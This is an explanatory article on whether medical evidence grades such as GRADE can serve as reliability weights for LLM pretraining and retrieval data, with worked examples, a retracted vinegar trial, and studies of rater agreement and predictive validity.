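# Grading source reliability when weighting pretraining and retrieval data

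## What a reliability weight is and where it can be applied

Large language models learn from text collections that are too large for anyone to read and that mix clinical trials with sales copy. A reliability weight is a number that raises or lowers a document's influence on a model according to how much a careful person would trust that document. Medicine is an obvious place to look for such numbers because it has formal schemes for grading evidence. The best known is GRADE, which rates the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low.

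### How a document reaches a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) traces the method back to statistical models that predicted each word from the few words before it. Current models do the same task with much longer stretches of text, and they develop abilities such as translation and question answering without being explicitly trained for them.

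The text that goes into this process is the pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full details of its corpus. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by filtering for length, symbols, spam and language and then removing duplicates. After adding other material and choosing how much of each kind to use, they trained on 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. Some corpora are larger. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion training tokens for its biggest model.

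The Olmo figures imply an average document of about 1,500 tokens, or somewhat more than a thousand words, which is roughly one part in four billion of the training. Engineers adjust the smaller Olmo model's parameters after each batch of four million tokens, some one and a half million times in all, so an average document supplies about one part in 2,600 of a single adjustment. That is surely negligible for grammar or general style. It may matter for a narrow fact, because few documents deal with the fact and a document's influence probably depends on its share of those few.

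A reliability weight enters as a multiplier. Ordinary pretraining minimizes the sum of −log p over every token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With weights, the quantity to minimize becomes

loss = Σ_d w_d · Σ_t (−log p_{d,t})

Here d runs over documents, t runs over the tokens in a document, and w_d is the weight of document d. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting a document's weight to 0 removes it. A weight of 7 has only roughly the effect of seven copies of the document, because the model changes between copies and learns less from each repeat.

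Documents can also reach a model after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages that match a user's question and puts the best few in the prompt with the question. The model writes its answer with those passages in its context, and its parameters don't change. If the system retrieves five passages, each is a fifth of the retrieved material, so misjudging the reliability of one can damage that answer much more than misjudging one training document would. The mistake affects only answers for which the system retrieves that passage.

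### Source, document, claim and body of evidence

"Reliable" can describe a publisher, a text, a statement or a whole literature. One of these can be reliable when another is not, as in the case of a trial of apple cider vinegar.

In March 2024 the journal *BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* published a trial in which 120 overweight and obese young people in Lebanon drank diluted vinegar or a placebo every morning for 12 weeks. The vinegar drinkers lost 6 to 8 kilograms on average, according to Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025). Newspapers quickly covered the trial. The National, an English-language daily in the United Arab Emirates, published *Can apple cider vinegar really aid weight loss?* (2024), which described the groups and doses, reported "significant reductions" in weight, and quoted a doctor who wanted more definitive studies.

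Two months later the research-integrity consultant James Heathers reviewed the trial's numbers on ResearchHub, in *Apple Cider Vinegar For Weight Management* (2024). The groups were more alike in age, height and weight than random assignment would normally make them. The claimed effect was also about 50% larger than that of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, over the same period. Statisticians working for the publisher, BMJ Group, later failed to replicate the results from the authors' data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2025, and BMJ Group told journalists to stop using the findings.

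A reliability weight can be applied to a source, meaning an author, publisher or website. The National is an established newspaper and BMJ Group is a leading medical publisher, so both would get good grades, probably deservedly. Grading a source takes little work because one judgment covers everything a publisher puts out, but for the same reason the grade cannot pick out the one bad trial. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) gives an idea of how much a site-wide average hides. The study ran ten automatic classifiers, most of them built to judge a page's value as training text, over three million pages from 532,628 websites. Between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores was between sites, and the rest was between pages of the same site. Those scores do not measure trustworthiness, for which the share of variation between sites may be higher or lower.

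The document is the individual text. The National's article is good by most standards, since it conveys the study accurately and hedges. The trial paper also looked good in form, because its stated design was randomized, double-blind and placebo-controlled, which evidence pyramids (rankings of study types) place near the top. A grader who went by design alone would have marked it highly until the retraction. The journal's notices would not have helped either, because the journal attached no expression of concern in the 16 months after Heathers published his review.

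A document usually contains several claims, which can differ in reliability. The National's article correctly states that researchers reported a large weight loss. It also repeats their finding that vinegar produced the loss, which the trial no longer supports, and warns that undiluted vinegar can irritate the throat, which never depended on the trial. A single weight on the article raises or lowers all three claims together. Filtering by claim has the opposite problem, because removing every text that contains the weight-loss claim would also remove BMJ Group's retraction statement, which repeats the claim in order to withdraw it.

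A reliability weight can also be applied to a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one question and one outcome. *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten trials, including the Lebanese one, and estimated an average weight loss of about 7.4 kilograms. It appeared four days before the date on the retraction notice. *Vinegar Consumption and Health* (Shahmohammadi, Amiri Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve trials of various vinegars without the Lebanese one and estimated a loss of about 1 kilogram, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.6. The reviews also differ in their other trials and in their methods, so the retracted paper does not account for the whole gap. Still, the pooled trials are a better place to start than any single paper, and they suggest that vinegar may reduce weight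 slightly.

Even a grade at this level needs checking. Shahmohammadi and colleagues rated the certainty of the weight result high under GRADE, although they judged most of the trials behind it low quality. Their introduction still cites the retracted trial.

Counting documents cannot replace grading the evidence. By May 2024, 127 media outlets had mentioned the trial. Deduplication removes near-identical copies from a corpus, but it would not remove a hundred articles that each describe the same study in different words. A system that counts agreement would treat those articles as confirmation, although they all rest on one set of measurements.

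### Where a grade can enter

Engineers can use a grade to drop a document from the corpus, sample it more or less often, label it, or rank it at retrieval. The requirements for the grade differ among these uses.

Dropping documents requires a cut-off, and the grade has to be accurate near it. Differences between documents well above the cut-off don't matter. Errors can do serious harm, though, because dropping a document removes everything in it, including sound claims. Grading also has to take very little compute per document. In *Gaperon*, a report on a set of French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) spent roughly 2,800 GPU-hours running a small classifier on at most the first 512 tokens of each of 6.5 billion documents. Many retractions, conflicts of interest and faulty statistics would not show up in the first page or so of a text.

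Sampling requires more than a ranking, because developers must decide how many times more often the model should see a good document than a mediocre one. *Olmo 3* gives an example curve that discards the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times, a limit the team found by experiment. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, recommends repeating documents according to signals of quality, and suggests the number of years a page has stayed online as a simple one. Other developers don't distinguish by quality within the data they keep. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model built so that outsiders can audit its training, the developers set the share of each dataset by its size on disk and repeated no documents. Medical grades are better suited to dropping documents than to sampling them, because they rank "high" certainty above "low"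 without specifying whether the ratio should be two or twenty.

Labelling allows every document to stay in the training data at full weight. Engineers put a source label, such as a web address or a tag, in front of the text, and the model can learn how different labels go with different kinds of content. A wrong label does less harm than a wrong deletion because the text stays in the data. The labels need to be consistent, since the model can learn little from "high" if it means one thing on medical pages and another on news pages. They must also be useful after training, when somebody wants answers that draw on the better documents.

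A retrieval system ranks sources separately for each question. It compares perhaps a few dozen candidates on the same subject, so it can grade them more slowly and carefully, but it has to trade reliability against relevance. Someone who asks whether vinegar helps with weight loss uses almost the exact words of The National's headline, so a search engine that matched wording alone might well rank that article above the retraction statement.

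Another advantage of retrieval is that an operator can change a grade overnight. The web pages in the *Olmo 3* corpus stop at the end of December 2024, so they can include the vinegar trial and its press coverage but not the retraction nine months later. Even older retractions seem to have little effect on models. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without internet access. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, the answer was that the article had not been retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, with 28 false retraction claims for 34,070 sound articles, so "not retracted" looks like a default answer. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar failure in an Olmo 3 model, which answered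 confidently from a claim that later work had overturned, though this is a single example.

### Reliability and quality

A document's reliability is how likely its claims are to be true. Engineers already grade billions of documents for what they call "quality", but the word is misleading in this context. Ostendorff defines quality as a classifier's "predicted usefulness for pretraining", and adds that this is only a proxy for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do.

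Quality and reliability surely overlap, since spam is low in both. But a novel or a working piece of code can be excellent training material without making any claim about the world, and a fluent paper built on faulty data can look high-quality. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* was trained on examples of good text that were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from an internet forum, and on examples of bad text from a broad sample of web pages. That procedure doesn't check a page's facts. Presentation alone can also change a score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia would reverse one widely used filter's decision for about 7% of them, letting in text it would otherwise have kept out.

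Godey and colleagues came closer to grading reliability. They had a large language model rate half a million documents on six criteria, one of which was factual reliability and the use of credible sources, and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Their final models wrote more fluent and coherent text than comparable models but did worse on benchmarks. This does not show that reliable text lowers scores, because the other five criteria had nothing to do with truth and the rater had only the text to go on. Also, in an early trial, small models trained on the best-rated tenth of their English web pages did about as well on benchmarks as those trained on a leading educational dataset. At most, the results suggest that a developer who chooses data by benchmark score alone could throw away a filter that improves a model in other ways.

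Grades designed for bodies of medical evidence would be hard to use as weights on individual documents of every kind. Castagna and colleagues screened 2,961 records to find ten trials that answered one question about vinegar, while a corpus holds billions of documents, many of which answer no question that a trial could settle. To apply a medical grade to a web page, someone would have to find the claims on the page, match each one to a question that reviewers have already graded, decide how to treat a page that reports a well-supported finding badly, and convert a grade such as "moderate" into a number.

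## How evidence pyramids and GRADE reach a grade

A reader using an evidence pyramid grades a study by its design alone, which takes a minute. GRADE requires a team to gather every study of a question and make a series of judgments about them, which can take months. GRADE uses the pyramid's main distinction, between randomized trials and everything else, only as a starting point.

### Evidence pyramids

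The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination drew up one of the first rankings of medical evidence in 1979, to decide what belonged in a routine check-up. It put findings from at least one proper randomized trial at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Teachers of evidence-based medicine later drew such rankings as a pyramid. Versions differ, but the usual levels, from the top down, are:

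- systematic reviews, which collect all the studies of a question and often pool their results
- randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment
- cohort studies, which follow people who did and didn't get it
- case-control studies, which start from people with and without the outcome and look back at who had the treatment
- case series and case reports, which describe patients without a comparison group
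- expert opinion

The order mostly reflects how well each design deals with other causes of the outcome. For example, older people who sign up for a balance class may be fitter than those who don't, and might have fallen less often anyway. Researchers can adjust for fitness if they have measured it, but not for causes they haven't measured or thought of. Random assignment tends to balance all of these causes, especially in large trials. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a trial carry an unknown gene that makes them fall more. If they are randomly split into two groups of 500, each group gets between 88 and 112 carriers about 95% of the time. In a trial of 20 people with four carriers, split into two groups of 10, one group gets at least three carriers more than half the time.

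A program could easily apply a pyramid by searching abstracts for the word "randomized", but that label is a weak guide to how well researchers ran a study, as the vinegar trial showed. Labels are even less reliable lower in the pyramid. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) concludes that terms like "cohort" are too ambiguous to place a non-randomized study accurately in a traditional hierarchy. Even trained methodologists often disagree about which label fits, and many study reports omit the design or misstate it.

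### The question and the starting grade

An international group of methodologists published GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) in 2004. More than 100 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization, according to *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future*. In 2025 the BMJ ran a seven-part series on a simplified version, Core GRADE, led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University, one of GRADE's originators. The two versions share most of their steps.

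Raters first frame a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, a format that *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains in detail. For example, they might ask whether weekly balance classes, compared with usual care, reduce the number of people over 70 who fall within a year. Raters choose the outcomes that matter to patients, including harms, and grade each one separately. Falls, broken hips and sore knees would get three grades even if the same trials measured all of them.

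Raters also have to decide what they want to be certain about. Since 2017 the GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method, has defined certainty as how sure raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, 2025). The threshold can be zero, in which case raters are grading their certainty that the treatment works at all. It can also be the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. A team can therefore be highly certain that a drug prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients without knowing whether it prevents 15 or 50. It can also be highly certain that a treatment has little or no effect.

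GRADE starts a body of randomized trials at high certainty and a body of observational studies at low. Observational studies start lower because of residual confounding, meaning differences between the groups that remain after statistical adjustment. The GRADE working group lets them start at high if raters use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomized studies. Raters using it already judge confounding in each study, so starting at low would count confounding twice. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the low start. They expect both routes to end at the same grade, since confounding usually lowers the rating by about two levels anyway.

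The GRADE guidelines make an exception for harms that almost never happen without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the researchers needed no comparison group, and such evidence can count as high certainty.

### Reasons to lower or raise the grade

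Raters then consider five reasons for lowering the grade, usually by one level and sometimes by two.

Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in the studies pushed the results in one direction. In Core GRADE, raters classify each study as low or high risk and add up how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled result. If that share is above a cut-off between 55% and 65%, they normally lower the grade by one level. Otherwise they check whether the high-risk studies have different results from the low-risk ones. High-risk trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while low-risk trials found a reduction of one day, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the grade. Shahmohammadi and colleagues rated the evidence on vinegar and body weight high after judging most of the trials low quality, which is hard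 to reconcile with these rules unless the better trials carried most of the weight in the pooled result.

Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two invented sets of four trials. In the first set, the treatment cuts the risk by 24% to 29% in every trial. In the second, it cuts the risk by more than half in two trials and raises it by 17% and 25% in the other two. The pooled result for each set is a cut of about a quarter, but only the second set gives raters a reason to lower the grade by a level.

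Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs for Covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the drugs reduced deaths. Then the omicron variant spread, and the antibodies neutralized it much less well in the laboratory. A guideline panel decided the trials had become very indirect evidence, although nobody had found a flaw in them.

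Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, usually because the studies had too few patients or events. Raters check whether the 95% confidence interval crosses their threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) again uses the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. The evidence keeps its grade if the threshold is zero or five deaths per 1,000, but loses a level if it is ten, because the interval then crosses it. The grade therefore depends partly on a judgment about how small a benefit matters. An interval that includes both important benefit and important harm usually lowers the grade by two levels. Raters may also lower the grade by one level when small trials report an implausibly large effect, even if the interval doesn't cross the threshold.

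Publication bias is the distortion that results when disappointing studies are never published. Raters find it hard to judge because they have to guess at trials they can't see. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a check on 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who read only the published papers would have counted 48 favorable trials out of 51, while the agency counted 38 out of 74. A pretraining corpus built from published papers would have the same gap, and grading the 51 papers one at a time, however carefully, would not reveal it.

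Raters can also raise a grade, mostly for observational studies. One reason to do so is a large effect, because few hidden differences between groups are strong enough to double or halve a risk. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues suggest considering a raise of one level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify raising the grade one level.

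Another reason for raising a grade is a dose-response gradient, where larger doses go with larger effects. A gradient can mislead when something else varies with the dose. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. The remaining reason in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* is confounding that would make the effect look smaller. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the true benefit is probably larger than the observed one.

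### What Core GRADE simplified

Learning GRADE had meant working through two decades of papers, some out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents a new series as a remedy. Core GRADE covers only comparisons of one treatment with one alternative, and leaves out the networks of indirect comparisons that reviewers use to rank many treatments. Raters choose either zero or the minimal important difference as a threshold, and no longer have to separate small effects from moderate and large ones. They never need to lower a grade by more than one level for inconsistency. They can raise a grade for a large effect or a dose-response gradient, but confounding that works against the effect is no longer a separate reason to raise it. Raters instead consider the likely direction of any bias when they decide whether to lower the grade.

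The working group has not endorsed Core GRADE, and its recent work is more elaborate. Its *GRADE Guidance* on thresholds describes how to calculate separate cut-offs for trivial, small, moderate and large effects on each outcome. Cochrane, the largest producer of systematic reviews, says that the group's new GRADE Book will fully replace its old handbook by the end of 2026. In *What is GRADE?*, the group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches". Published reviews will therefore use the same four ratings under somewhat different rules, so anyone who collects these ratings should record which version of GRADE the reviewers used.

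### A worked example

In an invented example, reviewers find five randomized trials of balance classes for people over 70, with 1,700 participants in all.

| Trial | People per group | Fell (classes) | Fell (usual care) | Relative risk | Weight | Risk of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 300 | 81 | 102 | 0.79 | 36% | High |
| B | 200 | 58 | 62 | 0.94 | 24% | High |
| C | 150 | 36 | 50 | 0.72 | 16% | High |
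| D | 120 | 36 | 38 | 0.95 | 15% | Low |
| E | 80 | 21 | 26 | 0.81 | 9% | Low |

The relative risk is the share of people who fell in the class group divided by the share who fell with usual care. The reviewers average the logarithms of the five relative risks, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The pooled relative risk is 0.836, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.722 to 0.967. If 300 of every 1,000 people over 70 would otherwise fall in a year, classes keep 300 × (1 − 0.836), or about 49, of them from falling, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 83.

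The reviewers decide that a benefit is important if it spares at least 20 people per 1,000. Their estimate is above 20, so they rate how certain they are that classes have an important benefit. The trials are randomized, so the evidence starts at high certainty.

In trials A, B and C, the staff who asked participants about falls knew who had taken the classes. This would tend to exaggerate the benefit, and those trials carry 76% of the weight, so the reviewers take off one level for risk of bias. The five results differ by no more than chance would explain. The participants and classes match the question, and the reviewers find no missing studies when they search trial registries. They take off another level for imprecision because the interval includes benefits smaller than 20 per 1,000, but they don't take off two because it includes no harm.

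The final grade is low, so in Core GRADE's standard wording the classes "may" have an important benefit. If the reviewers had chosen zero as their threshold, the interval would not have crossed it, the same five trials would have been graded moderate, and the reviewers would have written, just as fairly, that classes "likely" reduce falls.

The example makes GRADE look more mechanical than it is. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, a user asks Guyatt about two large trials with a relative risk of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. Guyatt answers that he would be inclined to take off two levels for imprecision if the evidence had no other problems. If it had already lost a level for another reason, taking off only one might be better, provided that "low" seemed right overall. Raters are supposed to reach a grade that matches their informed judgment, and they may adjust the deductions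 to get there. A program that only added up deductions would therefore sometimes reach a different grade from the experts, and one trained on the experts' deductions would be learning from numbers they had partly chosen to fit the final grade. How well such grades predict which findings last is a separate empirical question.

### What the grade applies to

The grade does not depend on the publisher's reputation. Funding can matter, mainly as a reason to suspect that trials are missing. For example, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues say raters should consider lowering the grade by one level for a set of eleven trials of flavonoids for hemorrhoids, all sponsored by industry and none with more than 234 participants.

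The grade doesn't apply to any single paper either. Trial D could be excellent and still form part of a body of evidence rated low. Even its own risk of bias could vary by outcome. If many participants failed to return a quality-of-life questionnaire, that result would be doubtful, while the count of deaths could be complete. Guyatt tells users to grade the evidence even when only one trial exists. But raters are still judging an effect, and they have to consider matters outside the paper, such as whether other researchers ran similar trials and never published them.

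The procedure also works only for claims that one thing changes another. Raters could not use it on the statement that a journal retracted the vinegar trial, or on a definition of acetic acid. The working group has adapted GRADE to questions about prognosis and diagnostic tests, but most sentences on the web don't address those questions either.

GRADE also rates the strength of a recommendation, as strong or conditional, separately from certainty. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels base recommendations on certainty, the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value, with costs and fairness as further considerations. Low certainty normally permits only a conditional recommendation, but there are exceptions. The panel on Covid antibodies had only very indirect trials for the new variants, but still recommended strongly against the drugs because they were very unlikely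 to work. A panel could also be highly certain that a drug shortens a cold by an hour and have no reason to recommend it.

### One number per document

A low grade describes how certain researchers are about a finding, so a document that reports that uncertainty correctly is still reliable. Suppose an engineer weights web pages about balance classes by the grade for those classes. Because the evidence is rated low, a careful review concluding that classes may reduce falls would get a low weight, and so would an advertisement promising that they will, although only the review is accurate.

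The medical search service Trip Database had a similar problem with AI-written answers. In April 2026 it described a scoring system it was developing, which rated the strength of the evidence separately from how well the answer used it. An answer comparing a salicylic acid ointment with petroleum jelly scored 1 out of 3 for evidence, because almost no direct evidence existed, and 3 out of 3 for quality, because it explained the difference and noted the lack of direct evidence. Averaging the two scores would have made the answer look mediocre.

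A single number also doesn't show why the evidence was rated down. Small, well-run trials can rate low because of imprecision, but their errors are random and would tend to cancel out over many such trials. Biased trials often err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help. A developer might reasonably want to reduce the influence of biased trials but not small ones, and can't tell them apart from a rating of "low" alone.

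A high grade is also hard to turn into a weight. If reviewers are highly certain that a treatment does nothing, pages that say so deserve a high weight and pages that call it a cure deserve a low one, so the engineer has to know what each page claims. The right weight also depends on the date of the evidence and what the user wants to know. A 2021 report on Covid antibodies is good evidence about the virus of 2021 but poor evidence about omicron. A retrieval system could store each grade with its question, outcome, threshold and date, and check them against the user's question, but a fixed training weight on a whole document can't change with the question.

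## How well the grades predict which findings last

A grade can serve as a reliability weight only if competent raters usually agree on it and findings with high grades last better than findings with low grades. Researchers have tested GRADE for both, with mediocre results, although the top grade does seem to be informative.

### Agreement between raters

Studies of inter-rater agreement often report kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of grades and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

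Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, applied GRADE to three reviews from their own research center, on drugs for bronchiolitis, surgery for torn shoulder tendons and pain relief after hip fractures. Two experienced reviewers graded each review independently, making 111 overall judgments in total. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 for bronchiolitis and 0.18 for hip fractures. In the shoulder review, one rater gave every outcome the same grade, which makes kappa impossible to calculate, but the two raters agreed 58% of the time.

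The raters agreed little on precision, with kappas of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They often had no accepted threshold for an important benefit, and sometimes had no pooled estimate to compare with a threshold. Some raters, but not others, reserved "very low" for questions with no evidence. Only four raters took part, so the exact figures don't mean much, but other raters would face the same problems.

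*The GRADE approach is reproducible* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, including Guyatt, 2013) reported better results. After two training exercises, ten methodology students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from about 0.3 to 0.66 among the students and from just under 0.3 to 0.72 among the members. It was higher still with more raters, at 0.74 to 0.80 for three and 0.79 to 0.84 for four.

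The standard formula for averaging independent ratings predicts almost exactly that rise, so the figures probably describe the average of several raters. If so, the formula gives a single rater a reliability of 0.49 to 0.56 with GRADE, and below 0.2 without it. GRADE would still be a large improvement on intuition, but one person's grade would be fairly noisy even after training.

A larger study, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), had a similar result. Pairs of professional reviewers graded 160 bodies of evidence under a US government version of GRADE. Reliability was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68). Nearly half of the 13 raters had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer.

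It isn't clear which step of GRADE causes the most disagreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarizes earlier research as finding that imprecision is among the most consistent judgments and indirectness is the hardest to judge consistently, nearly the reverse of what Hartling and colleagues found. But *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* reports a kappa of only 0.43 between the original reviewers' imprecision ratings and new ratings that followed the official handbook.

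A pretraining corpus is too large to grade by hand, so agreement between people and language models also matters. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models' ratings of risk of bias with human ratings. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.27 and 0.39 on Cochrane's older rating tool and between 0.06 and 0.13 on its replacement. Those models, which include OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek v3, are now well behind the best, and human raters also disagree with each other. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with reviewers more than some pairs of human raters have agreed with each other, but less than the best pairs.

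Better models would still depend on human choices. The Core GRADE group, which is building its own AI rater, reported on the website of the EBHC Conference on evidence-based health care that a reviewer still has to supply the question, the threshold and a source for the baseline risk. Web pages in a corpus do not come with these inputs.

### Two tests of prediction

Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether a grade predicts that an estimate will stay stable as new trials appear. They started with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomized trials, and treated the final pooled estimates as correct. They then pooled only the earliest trials in each, for example the first four or six, and gave raters a summary of that early evidence. An early estimate counted as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar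 in size, which the team defined in three different ways.

In an earlier survey, 208 experts said how often they expected findings of each grade to remain stable. They expected at least 86% of high-certainty findings to remain stable, but 12 to 13 of the 17 early estimates graded high did so (71% to 76%). They expected at most 33% for the lowest grade, but 54% of those estimates were stable even under the strictest definition of stability. Only the moderate grade clearly matched expectations.

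The study also calculated a concordance index. Take one early estimate that proved stable and one that did not. The pair is concordant if the stable estimate had the better grade and tied if the two grades were the same. Over all such pairs,

C = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Gartlehner and colleagues found an index between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stability. Random grades would average 0.5, and perfect grades would reach 1. Given the study's mix of grades, about a third of pairs should be ties, so an index of 0.57 means that the grades order roughly 41 of every 100 pairs correctly and 27 incorrectly, and tie on the other 32.

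The mismatch with the experts' expectations is easier to fix than the low concordance index. When the team replaced those expectations with the nearest values inside the experts' ranges, the fit became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. A developer could similarly re-estimate how much a "low" grade is worth, but that would not improve the index, which depends only on the order of the grades.

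The study's design probably understates how well low grades predict which findings won't last. The sample included only bodies of evidence that eventually earned a high grade, so it left out early findings that later trials put in doubt and findings that nobody followed up with enough good trials. Those are the cases a low grade should warn about. The early trials also form part of the final estimate, so the early and final estimates agree more often than independent ones would.

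*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, whose authors include two members of the GRADE Working Group, concluded that many low grades are too strict. A defender of GRADE could object that the study tested an old meaning of the grades. GRADE used to describe high certainty partly as a forecast that further research was unlikely to change the estimate, but the current definition is about which side of a threshold the true effect lies on. An estimate that falls from 40 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients to 25 has changed a lot but is still above a threshold of 10.

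In 2024, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues ran a more natural test in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*. For 150 Cochrane reviews of randomized trials that reviewers had updated with new data between 2016 and 2021, they compared each review's original grade with what later happened to its main result.

| Original grade | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update | Share |
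| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 29 | 27 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 31 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 21 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates typically changed by a factor of 1.06, as when an odds ratio of 0.80 becomes 0.85. The typical factor for the other grades ranged from 1.12 to 1.33, with no clear order among the grades.

The concordance index calculated from the counts in the table is 0.60. Merging the three lower grades into one reduces it only to 0.59, so nearly all the predictive information comes from whether reviewers rated the evidence high certainty. If a developer gave the four grades weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, "very low" findings would get a third of the weight of "moderate" ones, although updates left the two groups unchanged about equally often. Using one weight for high-certainty findings and another for all the rest would fit these data about as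 well and be less affected by disagreements between raters about the lower grades.

A weighting scheme with only two levels still needs a ratio between them, and very different ratios can be drawn from the data. High-certainty findings stayed the same 1.3 times as often as the rest, but the rest changed four times as often as high-certainty findings. Using the first ratio would favor high-certainty findings mildly, while using the second would favor them strongly.

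The share of results that lasted fell more steadily with the number of limitations reviewers recorded than with the grades. Results kept their direction and significance in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. A system that stored the reasons for a grade might therefore predict better than one that stored only the grade.

Findings with the top grade are stable partly because updates add too little data to change them much. The typical update of a high-certainty review reduced the standard error by 13%, which corresponds to adding about a third more data, and that can't move an already precise estimate very far. I also expect both studies to miss errors that trials share. If every trial of a painkiller fails to hide who got the drug, later trials may repeat the exaggerated result of the earlier ones, and the estimate will look stable.

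### Retracted trials inside systematic reviews

GRADE's five reasons for lowering a grade rest on the assumption that researchers ran the trial they describe. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when that assumption is doubtful. They found 1,330 retracted randomized trials, traced them into 847 systematic reviews, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%.

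One of these meta-analyses compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. It pooled 19 trials and found a relative risk of 1.36 (interval 1.05 to 1.77). After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, three remained, and the relative risk fell to 0.94 (interval 0.67 to 1.33).

The percentages cover only meta-analyses that included a retracted trial, so the share of all meta-analyses that such trials distort must be much lower. Removing a sound trial can also change the result of a small meta-analysis. Removing trials retracted for reasons unrelated to their data reversed the effect in 8.0% of cases, against 8.5% for trials with data problems. Much of the change may therefore come from having fewer data. A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covered 50 reviews from leading general medical journals, according to the French research center CRESS. Statistical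 significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, according to the doctors' reference site GPnotebook.

About 38% of the reviews in Xu and colleagues' study appeared after a journal had retracted a trial they included. Xu and colleagues traced the worst-affected reviews into 157 guideline documents. Only 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. A retrieval system could do better than most reviewers just by checking each review's list of trials against a retraction database.

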